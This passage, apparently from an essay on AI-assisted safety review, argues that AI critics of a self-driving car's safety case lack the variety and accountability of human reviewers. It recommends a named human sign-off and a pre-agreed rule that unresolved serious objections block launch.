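However, many AI critics aren't equivalent to a large review team. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Six copies of one language model wouldn't have that variety, even if they were assigned different jobs. Human reviewers can also learn things that no document contains. For example, a driver might tell them that vans follow especially closely on one hill because they need speed to climb it. An AI critic would learn this only if somebody asked the driver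 or recorded the traffic.

The usual penalties for careless review don't apply to AI critics either. Haddon-Cave criticised individual managers at BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence, and later reviewers who could face the same criticism have a reason to read what they sign. Reducing an AI critic's reward may change how it behaves after more training, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for the car. A named person should therefore sign the decision and state which objections remain open.

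That person must also be able to stop the project. If the car's launch is a week away and a critic finds the van, a manager under pressure may call the risk tolerable and promise to deal with it later. The developer can make this harder by agreeing before the contest begins that a serious unresolved objection blocks the launch, and by giving someone who doesn't answer to the manager the power to lift that block.
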